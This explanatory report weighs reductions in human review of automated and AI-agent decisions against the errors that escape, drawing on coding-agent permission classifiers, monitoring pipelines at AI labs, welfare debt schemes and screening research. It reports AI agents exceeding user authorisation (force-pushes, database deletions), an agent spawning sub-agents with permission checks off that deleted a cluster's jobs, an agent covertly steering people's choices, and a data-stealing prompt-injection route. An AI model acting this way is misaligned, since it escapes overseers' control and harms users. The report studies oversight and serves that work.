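Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant at least 7 on a scale of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

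These developers were working on real projects, so this evidence avoids the main weakness of the tester study. But auto mode was still optional rather than randomly assigned, so the developers who chose it may have had safer tasks or been better at instructing the agent.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At the reported rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would have a lower rate of harm among flagged sessions but more harmful sessions overall. These counts are invented, and the real ones could equally favour auto mode, especially if its sessions are longer and contain more actions. Anthropic would need to publish the number of sessions in each mode and the share it flagged to settle this.

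### Danger and permission

The classifier did worse on an earlier test. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, so the 11% missed in August doesn't prove that the classifier has improved.

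The 17% miss rate is partly the result of Anthropic accepting more misses in return for fewer mistaken blocks. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it blocked too much harmless work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might respond with a force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history. The classifier would treat the request as consent to the force-push. Human reviewers should have the greatest advantage in these cases, because the person who typed the request knows what it meant. People in the August study had little chance to use that knowledge, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the projects weren't theirs.

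The 52 actions also provide some evidence that people catch what the classifier misses. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so people had stopped some of them at the prompt while working on their own projects. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the classifier's nine misses were among those refused at the prompt, so the overlap is unknown here, although it can be calculated for the testers.

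Independent tests in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) found much higher miss rates when requests left unclear what the agent was allowed to do.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, is a separate problem. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 such attempts, and none succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against an OpenAI model using OpenAI's similar Auto-review. The classifier accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models with no permission checks. The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether the classifier resists attacks better than people do.

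Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that might still work. In it, the agent follows a software package's instructions to run a helper program before the tests, and the helper steals the user's data. The command looks like ordinary test setup, so a hurried developer would probably approve it too. Willison's response is to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

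### What Anthropic still wants people to review

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It recommended the mode for people who had been skipping permission checks, and for tasks where the added safety of careful approval isn't worth the effort. By August it had made auto mode the default for most subscribers, because it judged that the typical user doesn't review actions carefully.

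By default, the classifier still blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no person has approved. Developers can also write "ask" rules, which restore the approval prompt for chosen commands, such as any that push code to a shared repository. These rules work best when there are few of them. When Yan let a third group of participants set their own rules, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that those rules prompted them about.

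Anthropic's current documentation warns against replacing review with auto mode for sensitive operations. Despite the tester study's results, the August announcement recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a company's customers depend on.

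## The case for keeping a person on every consequential decision

Anthropic advises keeping people on high-stakes production changes. Supporters of a broader version of this position argue that a person should be able to stop any decision that could seriously harm somebody, however good the automated check has become. They usually accept automation for other decisions. Even an article in Tech Policy Press that argues against monitoring everything equally distinguishes an agent that summarises meeting notes from one that runs compliance checks on a loan application.

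The cost rule treats a loan refusal like any other case, so if an error is unlikely enough, a review isn't worth its cost. People who want a person involved in every consequential decision give four reasons why this calculation is incomplete. The reasons are independent and call for different kinds of human involvement, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Problems for which nobody wrote a check

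A person reading the whole case can notice a problem that no rule or classifier was built to find. Allspaw makes this argument about engineers reading code.

*I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses a model to suggest headlines and search terms for about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions, and in October it rejected about one in six across the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

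At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, AI summarises the stories that reporters write. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that one summary in ten needs a fix. Some have clumsy grammar, which software could catch. Others miss what the reporter considers the most important point, and these are much harder to catch automatically because the standard is the reporter's own judgement of the story.

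The check is also quick. Vold says it takes the reporter between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and an editor another minute or two, while writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. These are one editor's estimates, and Trattner discloses that the paper and its owner help fund the research centre he directs. The speed also depends on the reviewer having just written the story. A fraud analyst who opens a stranger's account first has to work out what a right answer would look like.

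Automated checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for eleven months. The setting that turned them off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the logs didn't show the problem. But Anthropic's staff missed it too. Employing people who could spot a problem is little use unless somebody has the job of looking for it.

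### Someone to answer for the decision

Trattner writes that in the Norwegian newsrooms "the people who answer for the story still go last". Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at the group that owns both papers, said that keeping a human in the loop was a firm principle from the start. If a summary defames someone, that person can complain to a reporter and an editor who read it and chose to publish it.

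Making someone answerable for compensation doesn't seem to require human review of every decision. A firm that pays a forged invoice bears the loss whether or not a clerk looked at it, and a named manager could be answerable for an automated process without seeing each case. Review matters more for explanation, since a manager who never saw the case can describe the rule but can't say why anyone thought it fitted the person affected.

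Human review can also place accountability on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes systems in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A reviewer with five seconds per case and a target to meet is in that position. The accountability argument therefore supports human review only where the reviewer has the time, information and authority to reject a decision.

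### Someone to hear an objection

A person who loses a benefit or an account may know something that isn't in the data, such as that an employer reported the wrong dates. Contestability means they can raise this with someone who has the power to change the result. It requires that they find out about the decision, understand it and have time to respond, but it doesn't require a person to review every case beforehand.

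Anthropic publishes figures on one large system of this kind, its bans on user accounts. From January to June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 10.6% of appeals succeeded, but there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. If the same share of all bans had been wrong, about 1.2 million accounts would have been wrongly banned. The real number is probably much lower, because people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, but some wrongly banned users will not have appealed either. The figures don't show how many appeals a person read.

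An appeal process can correct individual errors without revealing how many were made. It also leaves the work of appealing to the person harmed, which matters most when that person is poor, ill or hard to reach.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Fast rollback can undo a bad code change, but it does nothing for a family that has already lost its home or a patient who has had an unnecessary operation.

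Some errors inside a computer system are just as final. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the company's document of that name, reports that an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People at the company found out through the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitoring covered the session.

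Human review after an action may also come too late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed. An automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an action could cause irreversible harm, a person has to review it before it happens.

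A defender of the cost rule could fairly answer that irreversible harm is a very large loss, L. If a review costs $5 and an error would lose $100 million, the rule requires a review unless the chance of error is below 1 in 20 million. Hardly any organisation could show that its check is that reliable, so for the worst outcomes the two positions lead to nearly the same policy.

### Fifty transcripts a week

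Pistillo and colleagues describe a process they call "handoff," in which AI companies delegate their own research and development to AI agents. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing the work and making the decisions, and they argue that companies have already handed off much of the reviewing. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50.

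Pistillo and colleagues take their figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, and the company's August risk report. Anthropic says its automated monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. Another automated stage then filters out likely false alarms and summarises the rest, so people see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues infer from the flag rate that it is 50 to 100 million a week. People would then read 0.0001% of transcripts or less. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

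The OpenAI figure is also an inference. Pistillo and colleagues calculate it from OpenAI's March post about monitoring its internal coding agents, and estimate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' sessions went to people. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, summarises a monitor of this kind, in which a model reads the full record within 30 minutes of a session's end and sends only problematic cases to human teams.

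The percentages are startling, but they cover only safety monitoring after the event. They exclude engineers who read an agent's code before merging it and managers who decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues say that people still control the consequential decisions at these companies. Reviewing only a small share of transcripts isn't wrong in itself either, since nobody could read 50 million a week and most are presumably harmless.

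The flags that the filter discards matter more. If one in every 1,000 discarded flags at Anthropic were a real problem (a hypothetical rate), about 100 real problems a week would go unread, twice the total number of transcripts that people read. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps, so outsiders have no good way to estimate the true rate.

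Human review might also be too slow in a crisis. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed a person, reviewers working at the present rate of 50 a week would take 100 weeks to read them. Anthropic could surely assign more reviewers, though perhaps not as fast as agents can act.

Pistillo and colleagues want each company to publish a list of decisions it will never delegate. They suggest candidates such as approving a costly training run, deploying a model and weakening the oversight of agents. They don't ask for a person to review every transcript. By their account, Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't said which.

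### Robodebt

Governments have already removed human checks from consequential decisions, and two cases are well documented. Neither system used modern AI, only simple rules that a clerk could have applied with a calculator, so the cases are evidence about removing people rather than about the accuracy of today's models.

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The welfare agency had long compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Before the scheme, when the two didn't match, an officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. Staff did this for about 20,000 cases a year. The new system sent letters automatically, at a peak of about 20,000 a week, and left recipients to prove they owed nothing.

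If people didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year. This works for someone with a steady wage, but not for someone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The student's annual income of A$26,000 averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would wrongly count A$13,000 as undeclared earnings while on benefits. Casual workers and people who moved in and out of work were the most exposed to this error, and they are common among people who claim benefits.

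In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Some of them may have owed something, but income averaging couldn't prove it. A royal commission heard evidence about people who took their own lives after receiving debt notices, and in 2023 it called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

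Recipients exposed the errors by complaining to journalists and sharing their cases online from late 2016, and some appealed. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging did not establish a debt. The department didn't challenge the rulings, and the tribunal didn't publish them. The scheme continued to use averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

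The removal of officers explains only part of this. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, so people knew about the central fault before the scheme began. An officer with orders to apply the same average would have produced the same debts. The old step had added a check with the employer before the government claimed any money.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Before then, staff investigated discrepancies in claims and judged whether claimants had intended to deceive. MiDAS did both in many cases. It compared claims with employers' records, sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two didn't match, and entered a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't answer within about ten days.

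MiDAS made a mistake similar to Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks, so a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March might seem to have done both at once. It also treated people who didn't answer its questionnaires as guilty, though many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. The penalty could reach four times the benefits in question, and the state took it from wages and tax refunds.

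Claimants' lawyers recognised the pattern as appeals accumulated, and a group of claimants sued in federal court in 2015. Later that year, the agency stopped making findings without staff involvement and reviewed its old cases. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports the results of that review.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings of fraud | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
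|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

That comes to about 44,000 wrong findings, although some people probably had more than one. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a later case.

The table gives limited support to the case for human involvement. The error rate was about half as high where a person took part, though some of that difference may have arisen because staff handled different kinds of case. Even with a person involved, the agency wrongly accused people of fraud in more than four findings out of ten, so staff were not giving each case the careful hearing that the argument for keeping a person assumes.

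### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, comes closest to writing this position into law. Since 2018, it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

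Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators say human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A bank may therefore still be subject to the article if an employee clicks "refuse" after the software has in effect decided.

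Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

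Neither article requires a person on every consequential decision. Article 22 allows full automation under its exceptions, with a person available afterwards. Article 14 requires that people can intervene, but it requires confirmation before anyone acts only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match. The Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and its high-risk list doesn't include ordinary code review or invoice processing.

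Robodebt and MiDAS would probably fall outside Article 14 as well, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. But Article 22 covers a simple average as much as a neural network, which is sensible, since the type of system made no difference to the people with the false debts.

### The objection that oversight legitimises bad systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make things worse. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, put an official at the end of the process, and tell the public that a human makes the final decision. When an error occurs, the vendor can blame the official and the official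 can blame the software, while the algorithm stays unchanged.

This objection is serious because, if accountability is the reason for keeping a person, a reviewer who can't correct the system but makes it look respectable is worse than useless. Pistillo and colleagues concede that human sign-off can turn into rubber-stamping, and cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting.

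Defenders of human review answer that Green has shown a need to improve review, not to remove it. The Norwegian reporters may be a model for better review, since they know the material, handle a few cases a day and can change whatever they like. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the quality of review by planting deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and publishing the share of flawed proposals that people override. That would at least distinguish reviewers who exercise judgement from those who approve without it. Most organisations now ask the public to trust that their reviewers exercise judgement.

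A weakness of this reply is that the promise of better review can indefinitely excuse a system whose review never improves. Green's own proposal addresses this by putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then reject the plan. An agency that couldn't produce the evidence would have to keep making the decisions some other way, rather than run the algorithm without people.

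## What a reported reduction in human review measures

Organisations that withdraw reviewers usually report the result as a single percentage, but the quantity measured varies between reports. The MASAI trial's 44% was a reduction in readings of mammograms. Other reports count cases, minutes, approvals or interruptions. All of these measure how much less people do, not how many errors escape, so a firm could achieve a 100% reduction in any of them by removing all its reviewers.

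### OpenAI's 200-fold reduction

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands. It has to ask before taking most actions outside the sandbox, such as using the network. In manual mode, the user answers each request. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative in which a second Codex agent approves or denies the requests. They report that with this alternative, Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often.

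An illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI shows where the "200 times" figure comes from. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, where neither a person nor Auto-review examines actions. The other 720 needed approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone, so the figure is based on 720 interruptions versus 3, an exact ratio of 240.

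| What is counted | Manual approval | Auto-review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for a person | 720 | 3 | 99.6% fewer |
| Actions with no human decision | 92.8% | 99.97% | up 7.2 percentage points |
| Requests that a person or a model examined | 720 | 720 | none |
| Harmful actions that ran | not reported | not reported | unknown |

The sandbox accounts for most of the automation, since it already let 92.8% of actions through before Auto-review existed. Auto-review doesn't reduce the number of requests that get a review. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

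The comparison also assumes a user who would otherwise have answered every request. Trębacz and colleagues say that some users had switched to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox and doesn't stop for approval. Someone who moves from that mode to Auto-review gets slightly more interruptions and gains a check that Full Access lacked. Other users had written rules that allow any command beginning with "python". Such a rule would also reduce the 720 requests, but by letting more actions run unexamined, and OpenAI advises against it.

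Auto-review's approval rate is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI took requests from March 2026 that its own users had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, so the figure measures how rarely Auto-review rejects requests that users approved. Trębacz and colleagues present it as a measure of usability.

Trębacz and colleagues measured safety on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to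 block. That may be fair, but it means the result depends on how serious they think a case must be to block it.

Estimating the number of escaped errors from these rates requires knowing how often real requests are dangerous. Suppose Auto-review handles a million requests and misses 9.7% of the dangerous ones. Then 97 harmful actions will run if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, but only about one will run if one request in 100,000 is. The reported reduction in interruptions could be about 200-fold in both cases. These counts exclude harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

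### Cases and minutes

An interruption can take a second or an hour. Suppose each of the 720 manual prompts takes five seconds to answer, and each of the three that remain takes two minutes because the agent is stuck on something unusual. The number of prompts falls 240-fold, but the user's time falls only tenfold, from 60 minutes to 6. However, this calculation leaves out the delay that manual approval causes, because the agent sits idle until somebody answers.

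The gap between the share of reviews removed and the share of time saved matters most when a firm decides how many reviewers it needs. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, 800 are routine and take 2 minutes each to review, while 200 are difficult and take 15. Reviewing them all takes 4,600 minutes, including 1,600 for the routine cases. Automating every routine case removes 80% of the reviews but only about 35% of the time. If the firm also cut its reviewers' hours by 80%, it would have about 15 hours of their time for the 50 hours of difficult cases that remain.

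Routing rules tend to produce this gap because they let the easy cases through without review and leave people with the slow ones. The remaining reviews may also take longer than before if reviewers who see only difficult cases have to start each one from scratch.

Even a direct measure of time can mislead. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) measures efficiency as the days from opening a pull request to the final decision, divided by thousands of lines of code. A 500-line change decided in two days scores four days per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change decided in the same time scores two and looks twice as efficient. At Meta, where the typical change roughly doubled in size in a year, this measure could have halved even if everyone waited just as long. The paper sensibly measures signs of poor reviewing separately.

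### Rates and numbers

A failure rate can fall by 40% and still leave 20% more failures if the volume doubles, as in the earlier calculation for Claude Code's reverts. To keep the number of failures level, the rate has to halve when the volume doubles and fall by two thirds when it triples.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones and found that projects reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as those written by people. At that rate, a project that used Codex to merge three times as many changes could still expect 50% more reverts.

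The reviewers' workload also depends on volume. If a firm automates half its cases while its volume doubles, people review as many cases as before. Jarmak therefore recommends converting a monitor's rates into the number of cases people can expect to review. A system that escalates 1% of its cases sends people 10 a day if it handles 1,000 a day, and 10,000 a day if it handles a million.

Jarmak also warns against pooling different kinds of action into one error rate. Suppose that in one month an agent restarts a service 900 times and changes a database's structure 100 times, and 2% of each go wrong, giving 18 bad restarts and 2 bad database changes. The next month it does the same number of each, but 9 restarts and 11 database changes go wrong. The overall error rate is still 2%, but the database changes, which are harder to undo, have become more than five times as likely to fail.

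*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merged 34.5% of its AI-written pull requests and 30.5% of its human-written ones with no human review. These averages give a project with ten pull requests the same weight as one with a thousand, so the share of all pull requests merged without human review could be quite different. The share also depends on whether a review counts when the only human in the discussion is the change's author. If a project with the average rate for human-written pull requests announced that it no longer required human review, nearly a third of those changes would already have been merged without it.

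### Work saved at a fixed rate of misses

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, have been measuring reductions in human review for twenty years. They search databases, read thousands of titles and abstracts, discard most of them and read the remaining studies in full. Software can do much of the discarding, and an error escapes when it discards a relevant study and no researcher reads it.

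Papers in this field use "screening burden" to mean different things. *Artificial Intelligence Resources for the Screening of Titles and Abstracts*, a survey of this research, lists one paper in which the term means the set of records people have to read, and another in which it means the percentage by which their reading falls. A larger burden therefore means more reading in the first paper but less in the second.

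Cohen and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification*, used a better measure called work saved over sampling. It fixes recall, the share of relevant records found, before counting the saving. The usual level is 95%, which allows a miss rate of 5%. The formula, as Kusa, Hanbury and Knoth (2022), in *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks*, give it, is:

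work saved = (TN + FN) ÷ N − (1 − r)

N is the number of records, TN is the number of irrelevant records the software discards, FN is the number of relevant ones it discards, and r is recall. The first term is the share of records that nobody has to read. The second subtracts the saving that anyone could get without the software, by reading only a random sample. Reading a random 95% of the records, for example, finds about 95% of the relevant ones and saves 5% of the work.

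Suppose 40 of 1,000 records are relevant, and a reviewer using the software finds 38 of them after reading 300 records. The other 700 go unread, including 2 (5%) of the relevant ones. The work saved is 70% minus that 5%, or 65%.

The formula can also be applied to the thousand invoices described earlier. People didn't have to read 85% of them, but the automated checks missed 25% of the errors, so the work saved was 85% minus 25%, or 60%. If the firm had passed 850 invoices at random, it would have missed about 85% of the errors and saved no work by this measure.

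Cohen and colleagues tested a classifier on 15 reviews of drug treatments. At 95% recall, it reduced the reading for 11 of them, and by half or more for three. In Kusa and colleagues' table of the original scores, the saving ranges from nothing for antihistamines to 68% for ADHD drugs, so a single average would have been of little use to a team working on antihistamines.

Kusa and colleagues point out two limits of the measure. It ignores that some documents take longer to read than others. Its maximum also depends on how common relevant records are. The maximum is about 45% if half the records are relevant and 90% if one in twenty is. A firm with very few bad cases can therefore report a larger saving than a firm with many, even if its checks are no better.

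Calculating recall also requires knowing every relevant study. Researchers therefore test software on finished reviews, which lets them choose the stopping point with hindsight. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026), for example, picks the training round with the largest saving. A team in the middle of a new review can't tell when it has found 95% of the relevant studies.

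### The same saving with more misses

ASReview, a free screening program, ranks records by likely relevance. A person reads from the top, and the program updates the ranking after each decision. *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reported average work saved of 83% at 95% recall in simulations on finished reviews.

In *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, Steijger, Thissen and colleagues (2026) had a reviewer use ASReview on the records from a completed review of AI in dementia care. The reviewer, who had done most of the original screening, read at least 10% of the records and then stopped after 50 irrelevant ones in a row.

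| Method | Records read | Hours | Included studies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual screening | 4,690 | 19 | 30 |
| ASReview, default model | 830 | 4.3 | 16 |
| ASReview, more advanced model | 798 | 5.5 | 21 |

The advanced model cut the reading by 83%, the same figure as in the simulations, but the reviewer missed 9 of the 30 studies. The work saved over sampling was only 53%, because this measure subtracts the 30% miss rate from the 83%. Even 53% is slightly too high, because the researchers had given the program two of the 30 studies as examples, and the reviewer found 19 of the other 28.

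The reviewer saved 71% of the screening time, which was less than the saving in reading. Each record took about 15 seconds in the manual screening and about 25 with the advanced model, probably because the program puts the plausible records first. Some estimates ignore this difference in time per record. *Assessing the Ability of ChatGPT to Screen Articles for Systematic Reviews* (2023) assumed that each discarded paper would have taken about a minute, and so reported a saving of more than 24 hours. At 15 seconds per paper, the saving would be about six hours.

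Steijger and colleagues also report that both models reached 98% accuracy, but they warn readers not to give that figure much weight. Almost every record was irrelevant, so a program could score well just by discarding records. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, give an extreme example of a language model that rejected all 4,496 articles it classified, including all 172 relevant ones, and still scored 96% for accuracy. Of the 29 papers they examined, five claimed to save work, and none of these included the consequences of missed studies in the calculation.

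Requiring fewer misses can eliminate most of the time saved. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* estimates that prompts that found 72.2% of the relevant papers would save 8.4 to 8.8 weeks of work on a typical review. Prompts that found 98.8% would save only 1.1 to 1.2 weeks, because they also let through nearly all the irrelevant ones. These estimates are based on earlier research into how long reviews take, but the drop is large enough that the exact figures hardly matter.

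Some results are much better. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, a model would have cut the screening for one review by about two thirds without losing any study that the finished review included. It did discard 25 papers that people had chosen to read in full. If screening only has to deliver the right final set of studies, these were not errors, and the people had been too cautious. But somebody had to read the 25 papers before the team could know that none of them belonged in the review.

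People also miss studies, so the fair comparison is with how well human reviewers actually perform. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and language models on the same 1,131 records, 316 of which were later confirmed as relevant. One experienced researcher and a team of four trained students each found between 82% and 83% of the relevant studies, and the best model runs did about as well. One run using Gemini 3 kept 63% of the records for full reading, more than any other, but found only 77% of the relevant studies. Keeping more records for people to read therefore does not guarantee fewer misses. All these recall figures may be too high, because nobody checked the 209 records that the four main screenings had all rejected.

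### Counting the work of checking

A saving also depends on whether the team trusts the records the software discards. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing workload saving in LLM-assisted screening*, discuss a study that reported a 79% to 91% reduction in workload. They argue that this describes how the models sorted the records, while the time a team saves depends on how many of the discarded records it rechecks. They propose this formula:

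saving = 1 − (setup time + time reading kept records + time rechecking discarded records) ÷ time to read everything

Suppose a team would need 500 minutes to review 1,000 records at half a minute each, and a model discards 800 of them. If the team needs no setup and rechecks nothing, it saves 80% of that time. If it spends two hours on setup and rechecks 10% of the discarded records, it works for 260 minutes and saves 48%. If it spends the same time on setup and rechecks all 800, it works for 620 minutes, 24% more than without the model.

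Setup time matters less as volume grows. The same two hours would take 24 percentage points off the saving for a team with 1,000 records, but 2.4 points for a team with 10,000. A percentage reported by a large firm may therefore overstate what a small firm would save.

### What a claim should report

A reader could interpret most claimed reductions with a short set of figures:

- what the organisation counted, and what it compared the result with
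- the volume of cases before and after
- the minutes people spent on review before and after, including audits
- the number of escaped errors before and after, by type of case and severity

The hypothetical firm below doubles its caseload and automates its routine cases. As in the earlier example, a routine case takes 2 minutes to review and a difficult one takes 15.

| Per month | Before | After |
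|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Difficult cases | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Cases people decided | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Automatic passes audited | 0 | 800 |
| Hours of human review, audits included | 767 | 1,027 |
| Minor escaped errors, routine cases | 60 | 50 |
| Minor escaped errors, difficult cases | 40 | 60 |
| Serious escaped errors, routine cases | 1 | 6 |
| Serious escaped errors, difficult cases | 3 | 4 |

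The firm's staff spend 34% more hours on review than before, and serious escaped errors have risen from 4 to 10. Yet the firm could truthfully report that it had automated 80% of its cases, cut its rate of escaped errors by 42%, and reduced review time per case by a third. Most of the additional serious errors come from routine cases, which people no longer read before release, so the firm can investigate those first.

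The last four rows are the hardest to fill in. The MASAI researchers could count missed cancers because they followed the women after screening, and Steijger and colleagues had a finished review to compare with. Most firms have no such record and rely on complaints, reverts or audits, each of which finds only some of the errors. A firm can tell whether reducing review has let more errors through only if it searches for them in the same way and with the same effort before and after the change.

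## Whether the wrong answers are among the cases sent to people

Reviewers can correct only the wrong answers that reach them. Two firms can therefore use the same model, automate the same share of cases and employ equally good reviewers, yet let very different numbers of errors through because their rules for routing cases to people differ. In the fraud trial described earlier, the rule sent people only two of the agent's 21 errors.

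### Answering only when confident

Under many routing rules, the system answers when the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defers to a person, which researchers call selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, which equals the automation rate if no person checks those answers. Selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises the error too. A risk-coverage curve plots the error against coverage at every threshold.

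Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured this trade-off for a small language model that answered 10,705 questions, nearly all about a passage supplied with the question. The model got 81% right. The researchers trained a simple classifier to use the model's internal state to score how likely each answer was to be correct.

| Highest error rate allowed among automatic answers | Share of questions answered automatically |
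|---|---|
| 19% (no threshold) | 100% |
| 10% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 38.2% |

With a 5% limit, people would receive 38% of the questions. Of the answers they received, 43% would be wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, and these would include about five-sixths of all the wrong answers. A confidence score can therefore find most of the errors, at least when the questions resemble those used to train it.

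But the curve averages over every case. If one kind of case makes up 1% of the total, the system can do very badly on it with little effect on the curve.

### Where 299 errors go

Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases. It gets 0.1% of the 99,000 routine cases wrong and 20% of the 1,000 unusual ones. That makes 99 errors on routine cases and 200 on unusual ones. The system is 99.7% accurate, but two-thirds of its errors are in the 1% of cases that are unusual.

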